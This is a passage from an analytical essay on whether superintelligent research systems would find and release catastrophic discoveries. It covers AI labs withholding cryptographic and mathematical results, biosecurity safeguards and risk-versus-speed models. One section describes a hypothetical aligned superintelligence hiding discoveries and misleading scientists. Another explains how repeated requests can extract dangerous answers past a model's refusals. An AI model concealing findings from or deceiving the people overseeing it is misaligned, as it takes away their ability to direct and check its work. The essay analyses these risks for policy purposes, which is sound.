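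He lists other limits too. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and greater intelligence would not help much without a bigger accelerator. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and the need for people's consent slow research, though someone planning mass murder would ignore both. Medical researchers spend years on trials to prove that a treatment is safe and effective, but an attacker doesn't need to prove that a weapon is safe.

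Nielsen points out that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that humans are built with DNA. That depends on how life happened to evolve, so discovering it required experiments. Reasoning alone goes furthest where scientists already have an accurate theory and know the relevant accidents of history.

This suggests that a superintelligence might find some kinds of recipe much more easily than others. A good enough theorist could calculate the chemistry behind the fire on Nielsen's magnesium planet, so a superintelligence might predict the fire without experiments. But a recipe that exploits the human immune system depends on details that people have to measure. Recipes for ruin seem most likely in biology, where experiments slow research down most.

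That is some comfort, but biologists have already done an enormous number of experiments. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned from public data to predict the shapes of proteins, and it has now predicted more than 200 million of them. Biologists used to need long laboratory work to determine each one. But AlphaFold learned from decades of careful measurements, and few areas of biology have data as good. Nielsen says that virus design lags behind protein design, and that the experts he talks to disagree sharply about how far it will get.

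MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of particle physics and drug development. They reply to critics that slow fields don't prevent a century's worth of progress on average. That is true, but the average matters little here, because a recipe for ruin in biology comes sooner only if the relevant part of biology speeds up.

Few of the new weapons that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns about would be recipes for ruin. Swarms of tiny armed drones and vastly larger nuclear arsenals would need factories, so states or large companies would have to build them. Engineered pathogens come closer to the definition. They copy themselves, and the paper expects faster research to reduce the money and expertise needed to make them.

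The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate overemphasizes what AI can do in principle. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their view that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI's abilities from any effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene.

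Narayanan has also argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, she gives self-driving cars and programs that book travel as examples. Developers have to test these in real conditions and wait for data to learn how they fail, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

Both arguments are persuasive about most technologies. A new drug or a driverless lorry changes society only after thousands of organizations have adopted it. A recipe for ruin doesn't need wide adoption, because one group following it successfully may be enough. The need for real-world testing is a more serious obstacle. Nobody can test a recipe for ruin at full scale without carrying it out, so even a superintelligence might be unsure whether its design would work, though an attacker who doesn't mind failing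 could try it anyway.

### AI research in late 2026

No system yet meets the definition of superintelligence, but AI companies now use their models for a good deal of their own research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

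People still choose the questions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as a set of agents that take on limited pieces of work after people have decided what needs doing. It also says OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is nevertheless worried about the pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

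OpenAI's milestone concerns AI research, where an experiment is usually a computer program. It is a poor guide to how much a model could speed up biology, where researchers often have to wait for cells to grow. Carrying out tasks that people have defined also falls far short of finding something that people would never have found.

### Novices and weapons thresholds

A randomized trial published in February 2026 provides some direct evidence on whether AI lets unskilled people do dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent finished the main tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

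If the two groups were almost equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, chance could hide a large effect. A standard rough calculation puts the success rate with AI between 0.2 and 2.8 times the rate without it. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold improvement for these novices and these models, but not a doubling.

More than nine in ten people in each group failed, which suggests that a lack of practical skill was a serious barrier in 2025. This fits the history of weapons programmes. But the trial measured how well novices could follow a chatbot's advice. It could not test what a superintelligence might do, such as run laboratory robots, watch a user's hands through a camera, or find a procedure that needs less skill.

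AI developers also test their own models before release. Several promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability. A threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons is more relevant to discovery than the novice trial, because it concerns weapons that do not yet exist.

A company that judges its model to be below such a threshold is judging its own product, and the result applies only to that model, not to a later, much more capable system. Testing also gets harder as models improve. Examiners can check whether a model can correctly explain how an existing weapon works by comparing its answers with those of experts. But if a model describes a weapon that nobody has thought of, examiners have no correct answer to compare with, and they can't safely build the weapon to see whether it works.

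## Would a superintelligent research system publish what it finds?

In the opening example, the owners of a superintelligence could cut the chance of publication to 0.1 by keeping dangerous results to themselves. That figure is plausible if a few careful owners control superintelligent research, but much less plausible if many people do.

### Advantages over human science

Szilard needed laboratories in four countries to agree to keep their fission research secret. The managers of an AI company could make that decision in one meeting. If their system obeys, they could also avoid his dilemma about whom to tell by ordering every copy to drop a subject without giving a reason.

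A company can log everything its research system does, so it can check which copies came close to a dangerous result and seal their files. This is harder with human scientists, who carry half-finished ideas in their heads and mention them to friends. The company can also compare all the system's findings, which would help it catch the dangerous combinations that Nielsen worries about.

A machine has no career to protect, but its owners still lose something when somebody else gets the credit. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents, using a model closed to the public, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company had used their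 data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. People fought over priority even though machines had done the research. The article also notes that impressive mathematics could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch, so a company can have stronger reasons to publish than a professor has.

The last advantage is that a superintelligent system could estimate the dangers of every project before starting it, far more thoroughly than any funding agency has time to. The Canberra scientists learned what their mousepox virus could do only after they had made it.

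### What developers hold back now

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an early test of how somebody might misuse a model used to propose new medicines. They ran the test for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, using a model from the small American company where Urbina worked. Within hours, the model proposed thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity, including some known chemical weapons. Nobody made any of the new molecules, so the predictions remain unproven.

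The team published a warning but withheld the molecules. They admitted that in years of similar work they had never thought about misuse. Somebody has to ask whether a question is dangerous before a system can judge it. The warning also revealed that the exercise was possible, as Ted Taylor's remark had done for simple bombs.

The developers of Evo 2 tried to keep knowledge of some viruses out of the model itself. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organization, trained on about 128,000 genomes. The institute left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Nielsen reports that this worked in a narrow sense, since the model does very badly with viruses that infect people. But its developers caution that further training might undo the exclusion, and in general people can remove the safeguards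 on any openly released model. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to scientists who design gene therapies, because they need to understand viruses that enter human cells.

Leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data is in one way safer than training the model to withhold it, because a model can't reveal what it has never learned. This would protect less against a superintelligence, which might work out whatever its developers had left out.

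Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used a third approach in *Science* in 2025. They had found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and they helped fix it before publishing. Anyone can read their article, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who applicants are and why they want the material, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. Officials had wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers.

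Tiered access suits data that many researchers need and that would do limited harm if it leaked. It would be a poor way to store a recipe for ruin. If 100 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the recipe in a given year, the chance of a leak is nearly 10 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years.

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld more serious findings. They announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they said they would not publish their methods. Newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier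 than they had intended.

This is good evidence that AI companies will sometimes withhold a dangerous discovery, even when publishing it would bring them a lot of attention. It also suggests that the secret may not last. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The search can also be inexpensive. In the summer Anthropic had announced other cryptographic weaknesses, which one of its models found using $100,000 worth of computing, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

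The announcement may also help attackers, since they now know there is something to find. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios's observation that governments and companies have to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. The companies could accept that risk because a replacement for the weak encryption already existed, but someone who found a recipe for ruin might have no replacement to recommend.

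### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had handled other mathematical discoveries very differently two months earlier. On 21 September, it reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't say which. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

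International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, but did not publish its prompts or the model's name. The company had taken advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent researchers who accept no payment for the work. AGMAI stresses that it has no power over any company's decisions.

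Mathematicians mostly wanted more openness. AGMAI asked them how companies should release such results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommended that companies publish significant results as soon as possible, along with the prompts, the cost and the number of similar problems the model had failed to solve. The group would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on private models. Its three main principles are about releasing results quickly and human understanding, and none includes checking for danger first. Leaving out that check is reasonable for most of pure mathematics, but encryption also depends on mathematics, as the December announcement showed.

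OpenAI withheld the details of its results for at least two weeks while mathematicians complained, so a company evidently can hold back many machine-made discoveries at once. Checking them is harder. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a computer-checkable proof at about 42 per cent. Such a check can establish that a theorem is true, but somebody has to understand the theorem to judge whether it is harmless, because no program can establish that. One experienced mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, according to a colleague writing in Information Age.

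If an expert needed a week to consider what people might do with each manuscript, all 722 would take about 15 working years. Other AI systems could do much of this work, but even small error rates matter with so many findings. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 findings a year, of which ten are dangerous, and that reviewers miss 5 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless ones. They will release a dangerous finding about once every two years. They will also withhold about 200 harmless findings a year, so only about one in 22 of the withheld findings will be dangerous. Scientists who want those results will have a fair complaint, and reviewers will be under pressure to flag fewer findings.

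### Nielsen's case that refusal can't last

Nielsen argues in his 2025 essay that safeguards of this kind are unstable. People will want machines that discover useful truths, and these machines will also find dangerous ones. To stop a machine from revealing them, its developers have to draw a line between safe and dangerous knowledge, but people disagree about where it belongs, and their views change.

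The instruction to "understand reality as deeply as possible" requires no such line. Nielsen calls it a simple, well-defined goal with an objective target, and concludes that an unrestricted system is much easier to build than a restricted one. He expects some people to want the unrestricted kind, including armed forces, many open-source developers and idealists who value truth for its own sake. Elon Musk, for example, has called for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the universe. Developers of unrestricted systems could also reuse techniques from restricted ones, so work on safety would save them money. Nielsen therefore calls alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, "intrinsically an unstable situation".

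Some of his readers reply that people could align a superintelligence with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't cope with. Such a system would need to recognize dangerous technologies early, but people have done this, as Szilard did with the chain reaction and biologists did with mirror bacteria. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing danger, and it could then decline to continue the research.

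Nielsen's contrast between the two goals is less sharp than it looks. Nature determines the answer to each question, but not which questions to ask. A machine told only to understand reality might spend all its computing power on distant galaxies. Anyone who wants useful discoveries has to tell it what people care about, and people disagree about that as much as they do about safety. Even without the contrast, Nielsen's conclusion follows if leaving a restriction out is easier than making one work and if somebody capable wants to leave it out, both of which seem likely.

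How soon the situation breaks down depends largely on cost. Nielsen thinks the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, and that cheap ones will follow. If the first costs $10 billion and the price falls by two-thirds every year, an equally capable system will cost about $41 million after five years, which hundreds of organizations could afford. The table shows how much harder it becomes to keep a discovery secret if they all make it and decide independently whether to release it.

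| Developers who make the discovery | Chance that at least one releases it, if each has a 10% chance | Highest chance each can have if the total is to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.2% |

The figure of 0.1 in the opening example is therefore believable while there are about three careful developers, but achieving it with 50 would take extraordinary discipline.

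The readers' reply has a different weakness, which is that scientists have failed to foresee dangers as often as they have foreseen them. Louis Turner described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield. A superintelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but when a danger depends on facts that nobody has measured, even a superintelligence would sometimes learn of it only from the experiment.

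Where theory is good enough to replace experiments, foreseeing a danger can also reveal how to cause it. A system that worked out in advance how Nielsen's magnesium planet could burn would already have the recipe, and even if it told no one, the result would be in its records. In biology, it is easier to warn of a danger without knowing how to create it, as the report on mirror bacteria showed.

Nielsen and his critics are mostly answering different questions. The critics explain how one well-designed system could keep a dangerous discovery secret, and they may well be right. Nielsen argues that other people will build other systems, so the discovery will stay secret only until one of those systems makes it again. He sees one exception, in which a single organization with an aligned superintelligence gains total dominance and nobody else can build a rival.

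### States, thieves and persistent users

A government that wants weapons doesn't want to publish them, so its systems might keep secrets very well. However, it would deliberately use those systems to search for destructive technologies, which a company can forbid its own systems to do. A government would have little use for a recipe for ruin, but it may find one while looking for other weapons, and then it has to trust every official who knows the recipe to keep it secret.

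Central records make theft more rewarding. Klaus Fuchs could pass on only what he had learned before his arrest. A spy who copied a superintelligent research system would get its existing discoveries and could use it to make more.

Ordinary users could get dangerous answers without stealing anything if they can keep asking. Suppose a system wrongly answers one dangerous request in every 1,000. Somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A company that watches its records could cut that person off after 20 attempts, which would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. But if all 8,000 members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual made 20 attempts each, about 160 requests would succeed.

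Companies can avoid this by keeping their best research systems away from the public, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts. The companies would then decide which discoveries the public receives.

### The power of whoever knows

Interfluidity's blog post *Alignment is confinement* describes an extreme case of this dependence. An aligned superintelligence might conceal a discovery because it calculated that mass death would follow if people learned of it. It might even mislead scientists to make them less likely to discover it themselves. People would be safer, but they would no longer direct their own progress, and they might not know it. Outsiders could not tell whether the system had found nothing or was hiding what it had found.

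A more immediate worry is that the system's human owners could exploit findings they keep secret. Someone who alone knows of a new weapon can threaten everyone else with it, and an intelligence service that knows of a weakness in encryption can read the messages of people who still trust that encryption. Nielsen doubts that the companies racing to build superintelligence would remain uncorrupted by so much power. He raises a similar concern about surveillance, which gives the watchers power over the people they watch. A company could also call a finding dangerous just to keep something valuable to itself, and outsiders couldn't check.

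Secrecy also keeps findings from the people who would correct mistakes in them. Researchers found errors in some of OpenAI's manuscripts soon after they appeared. If a secret finding is wrong, a government might spend years preparing for a threat that doesn't exist, or trust a defence that doesn't work.

Even when the finding is right, outsiders can't prepare for a danger they have never heard of. The December announcement avoided this problem because the companies could tell everyone to change their encryption without explaining how to break the old kind. For a new disease, the equivalent would be telling hospitals exactly what to stock without revealing what the disease was or how anyone could make it. That would work only if the holders of the secret already had a treatment, and if nobody could work out the secret from the treatment.

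## Does faster research raise the total risk or only bring it forward?

Suppose that human scientists have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of making a discovery that leads to mass destruction. If that yearly chance, the hazard rate *h*, stays constant, the chance of such a discovery within *t* years is

1 − e^(−ht)

which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. If research runs ten times as fast, and the hazard rate rises with it to 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 63 per cent.

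People who think that faster research only brings the risk forward can fairly reply that the fast century contains a thousand years' worth of ordinary research, which would carry the same risk at the ordinary pace. If the risk comes from making discoveries rather than from the passing of time, a hundred years' worth of research carries a 9.5 per cent risk whether it takes a century or a decade.

Anyone who hopes to live through the next few decades has reason to prefer the first way of counting. But over the whole future, if the hazard rate never falls, disaster is certain however fast research goes. Faster research can change the total risk only if something eventually ends the danger, or if something else might destroy civilization in the meantime.

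### Defence and background risk

Suppose a defence that would make the discovery harmless will take 30 years to build, however fast research goes. If research continues at its ordinary speed, the chance of disaster before the defence is ready is 3 per cent. At ten times the speed it is 26 per cent, because scientists do 300 years' worth of research in those 30 years. But if the defence also arrives ten times as fast, after three years, the risk falls back to 3 per cent.

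A background risk has the opposite effect. Suppose the world also faces a 0.2 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by something it already has, such as nuclear weapons, and that a hundred years' worth of research would end both dangers. Doing that research ten times as fast would cut people's exposure to the background risk from a century to a decade.

| Assumption | Risk at ordinary speed | Risk at ten times the speed |
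|---|---|---|
| Count a hundred years of time | 9.5% | 63% |
| Count a hundred years' worth of research | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| A defence ends the danger after 30 years | 3% | 26% |
| Background risk until a hundred years' worth of research is done | 26% | 11% |

When the model includes both the defence and the background risk, the two research speeds are equally dangerous at a background risk of about 0.08 per cent a year. Above that level, faster research is safer.

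Natural disasters alone pose far less risk than that. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 over a century, is also far below the break-even point. A nuclear war that met Bostrom's lower threshold for devastation is much more likely than one that ended humanity, so the case for speed is stronger if lesser disasters count. The break-even point also depends on the invented 0.1 per cent, and would be ten times lower if dangerous discoveries were ten times rarer.

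### Staying put and moving on

Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. For example, the longer a planet goes without asteroid defences, the more likely it is to be hit. A step risk comes with a particular transition, and hurrying through the transition doesn't reduce it much. Bostrom's example is a minefield, which is no safer to run across than to walk across.

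*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to companies developing AI. A model in use has new chances to do harm every month, which is a state risk. Training a more capable model is dangerous in itself, which is a step risk. A company that slows down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

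Finding a recipe for ruin is a step risk, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Publishing it creates a state risk, because somebody might use it in any year until people develop a defence. The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* rightly points out that ideas in research papers do no direct damage until someone puts them into practice. For most technologies that leaves a long time to act, but for a recipe for ruin the time would be short.

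Slowing down can reduce step risk too, if people use the extra time to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI restraint, uses a hazard rate of the form

λ = e^(−S) × (h(F) + k(F) × speed)

where *F* is the ability of the AI, *h* is the state risk at that level, *k* is the step risk per unit of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In its worked example, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The figure is an assumption about AI and says nothing about pathogens, but the formula explains why a pause might help. Someone who stops halfway across a minefield gains nothing by standing there, but may gain a lot by looking for mines.

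### Should superintelligence come first?

Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before some other dangerous technologies. His main example was advanced nanotechnology, which might let people build destructive machines that copy themselves. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. If superintelligence came first, it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He developed the argument further in *Superintelligence*.

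Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when they arrive, but that a friendly superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

The advantage nearly disappears if people use the delay to make superintelligence safer. If the extra years of work cut the danger from superintelligence from 10 per cent to 2, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 11.8 per cent. Bostrom accepts in the book that people would have more time to learn how to control superintelligence if it arrived later.

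Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences. Nielsen (2024) replies in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes matters worse. His objection is stronger for recipes for ruin, because a superintelligence might find some that people never would. Even so, he has gradually come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies in time, a prospect he calls unsettling.

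### When growth makes the world safer

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have worked out the most detailed case for speed. In the simplest version of their model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They add up the hazard over all future time to get a total, *X*, and the chance that civilization survives is e^(−X). If δ(A) is the hazard rate at each level, then

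X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at level A) dA

The speed is in the denominator because a civilization that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level. Faster progress therefore lowers *X*, unless *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain anyway. Stopping progress forever is the worst choice in this model, since even a small constant hazard eventually kills everyone.

This result is about state risk. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cover step risk, which they call transition risk. They multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Since the time spent at each level is inversely proportional to speed, the total risk varies with speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

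| How the hazard rate responds to speed | ζ | *X* at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change | 0 | One tenth |
| It rises in proportion | 1 | Unchanged |
| It rises more than in proportion | 1.5 | About three times |
| It rises with the square of speed | 2 | Ten times |

In the row where ζ equals 1, superintelligence brings the risk forward without raising the total. This would be correct if each experiment carried a fixed risk, regardless of what else was happening at the time. But if running many experiments at once gave scientists less chance to learn from the early ones before starting the rest, ζ would be above 1 and the total risk would rise.

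Neither formula explains why technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they give up more consumption for protection, because extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. The risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

In their main example, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The rest pays for safety. The model requires β to be larger than α. If α is 1, β is 2 and technology becomes four times as advanced, people can keep the hazard constant by halving *x*, and they still consume twice as much as before. A society that gives up slightly more consumption than this can get steadily both richer and safer.

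The result depends heavily on that assumption, which guarantees that people can buy enough safety. They might not be able to if a recipe for ruin is cheap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a planner who sets safety policy sensibly, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, objected that governments often pay for dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and may continue to do so however rich they become. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, if the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

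Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of their own. In it, the hazard rate is *A* / (1 + t)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety improves with time, however fast technology advances. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2, and civilization has a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If *A* grows faster, as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible, because safety doesn't keep up with technology.

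Their basic result also assumes that every technology speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the overall speed of research. A superintelligence would probably not speed everything up equally, since it could write software or design molecules much faster than governments could install air filters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of the December 2025 version that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may well be high. This is a good argument against stopping all research forever, but a much weaker argument for speeding up the parts that are easiest to automate.

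### How much risk is progress worth?

Even if faster research raises the total risk, its benefits might outweigh that risk. The economist Charles Jones examines this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes consumption grow quickly but carries a constant yearly chance of human extinction, and a planner decides how long to use it.

Another year of AI adds a fraction *g* to consumption and risks everything with probability δ. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, the planner should continue while *g* is greater than δ × *v*. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, that means stopping when *v* reaches 10. If *v* starts at 6, the date depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

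- If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, *v* takes 40 years to reach 10. The planner accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption.
- If every doubling is worth half as much as the last, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

According to Bostrom's summary of Jones, the planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern with a different model. When people's desire for more consumption fades quickly as they get richer, they tolerate very little existential risk, however much growth AI offers.

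The risk estimates in Jones's paper are assumptions. Clancy used forecasts instead in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which compares the health and income that science brings with the harm from engineered pandemics that it might make possible. The forecasts came from a tournament that included both specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The two groups disagreed widely about the danger. If Clancy left out the chance that civilization ends, science was clearly worth its risks. If he included it, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued the distant future.

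A much simpler calculation than Clancy's shows why the distant future matters so much. Suppose an extra year of science makes life 1 per cent better for the next hundred years, a benefit equal to one good year for everybody. It also starts a dangerous period a year earlier without ending it any sooner, which adds a year of exposure. If the end of civilization would mean losing 100 good years, the benefit equals the expected loss at a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If it would mean losing 10,000, the two are equal at 0.01 per cent. People who agree on every fact about biology can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up science.

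Clancy takes seriously the view that safety deserves more weight than faster growth. But he notes that faster growth might be worth a higher yearly risk if it leads sooner to a society rich enough to spend heavily on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's work. In the simple calculation, the dangerous period would then both start and end a year earlier, so the extra exposure would disappear.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it increases a person's expected lifespan if

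(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette.

In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because safety work may go fastest just after a capable system exists and researchers can test it. An earlier launch is better if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

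The mathematician Olle Häggström is not persuaded by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead* he calls it an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself leaves out future generations and says that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. The paper is also weak evidence about the risk to civilization, because most of the deaths it counts against waiting come from ageing and disease, and civilization already survives about 170,000 deaths every day.

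Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* addresses the danger to civilization more directly by comparing the background risk of waiting with the risk of launching superintelligence. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when safety work raises the chance of success at the same proportional rate as the background risk lowers it. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by about a tenth of its value each year, a background risk of 1 per cent a year justifies waiting about eight years, while 0.2 per cent a year justifies waiting 23.

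### Choosing the order

Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but might still influence which technologies came first.

The policy can therefore work even if the completion conjecture is true and every important capability eventually arrives. Suppose a weapon and a defence against it each have a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year. The weapon has an even chance of coming first, and if it does, the defence takes another 50 years on average. The expected time with the weapon but no defence is therefore 25 years.

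| Change | Expected years with the weapon and no defence |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Halve the weapon's yearly chance | 17 |
| Double the defence's yearly chance | 8 |
| Speed both up tenfold | 2.5 |
| Speed up only the weapon tenfold | 45 |

Both technologies eventually arrive in every row. Speeding up the defence helps more than slowing the weapon by the same factor, because it makes the defence more likely to come first and also shortens the wait if it doesn't. The last two rows show how much the result depends on whether superintelligence would speed up the weapon and the defence equally.

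Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He says the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. Even without an outright ban, public opposition has plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

Nielsen finds it harder to decide which technologies count as protective. A missile shield, for example, might tempt its owner to strike first because it would weaken any retaliation. Bostrom has warned against kinds of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has vaccinated his own side, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective overall.

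These doubts are smaller for existing technologies. Nielsen readily classes fire-resistant building materials as protective, and he suggests regular independent assessments of newer technologies. A funder doesn't need a perfect classification to choose better disease detection over a new method of making viruses more transmissible. But the policy is least reliable for basic research, where nobody yet knows what the results will be useful for.

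### When more effort helps defenders

If attackers and defenders both get much better tools, either side might gain. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that in some conflicts, more investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Software is one of their examples, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws.

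In a simple version, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). As better tools raise *p* for both sides, this number rises from nine at 10 per cent to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to nine at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent, because defenders have by then found nearly all the flaws.

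This is a reason for optimism about superintelligence, but it applies less well to recipes for ruin. An attacker may need only one flaw. Even when both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains usable. Both sides would have to find 99.9 per cent to bring that chance below 10 per cent. The model also assumes that defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they find it. A software company can release a fix overnight, but nobody can fix a flaw in the human immune system that quickly.

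### The speed of institutions

Nielsen argues in his 2026 essay that defences don't automatically improve as fast as new threats are discovered. Starting a fire, for example, is much easier than defending against one. Defence often needs a coordinated response from the whole of society, which moves "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change".

Institutions also learn from disasters, which takes time and requires survivors. Nielsen notes that deaths per airline passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, partly because crashes gave manufacturers clear and costly feedback. People can't learn to handle a recipe for ruin this way, because its first use could destroy civilization.

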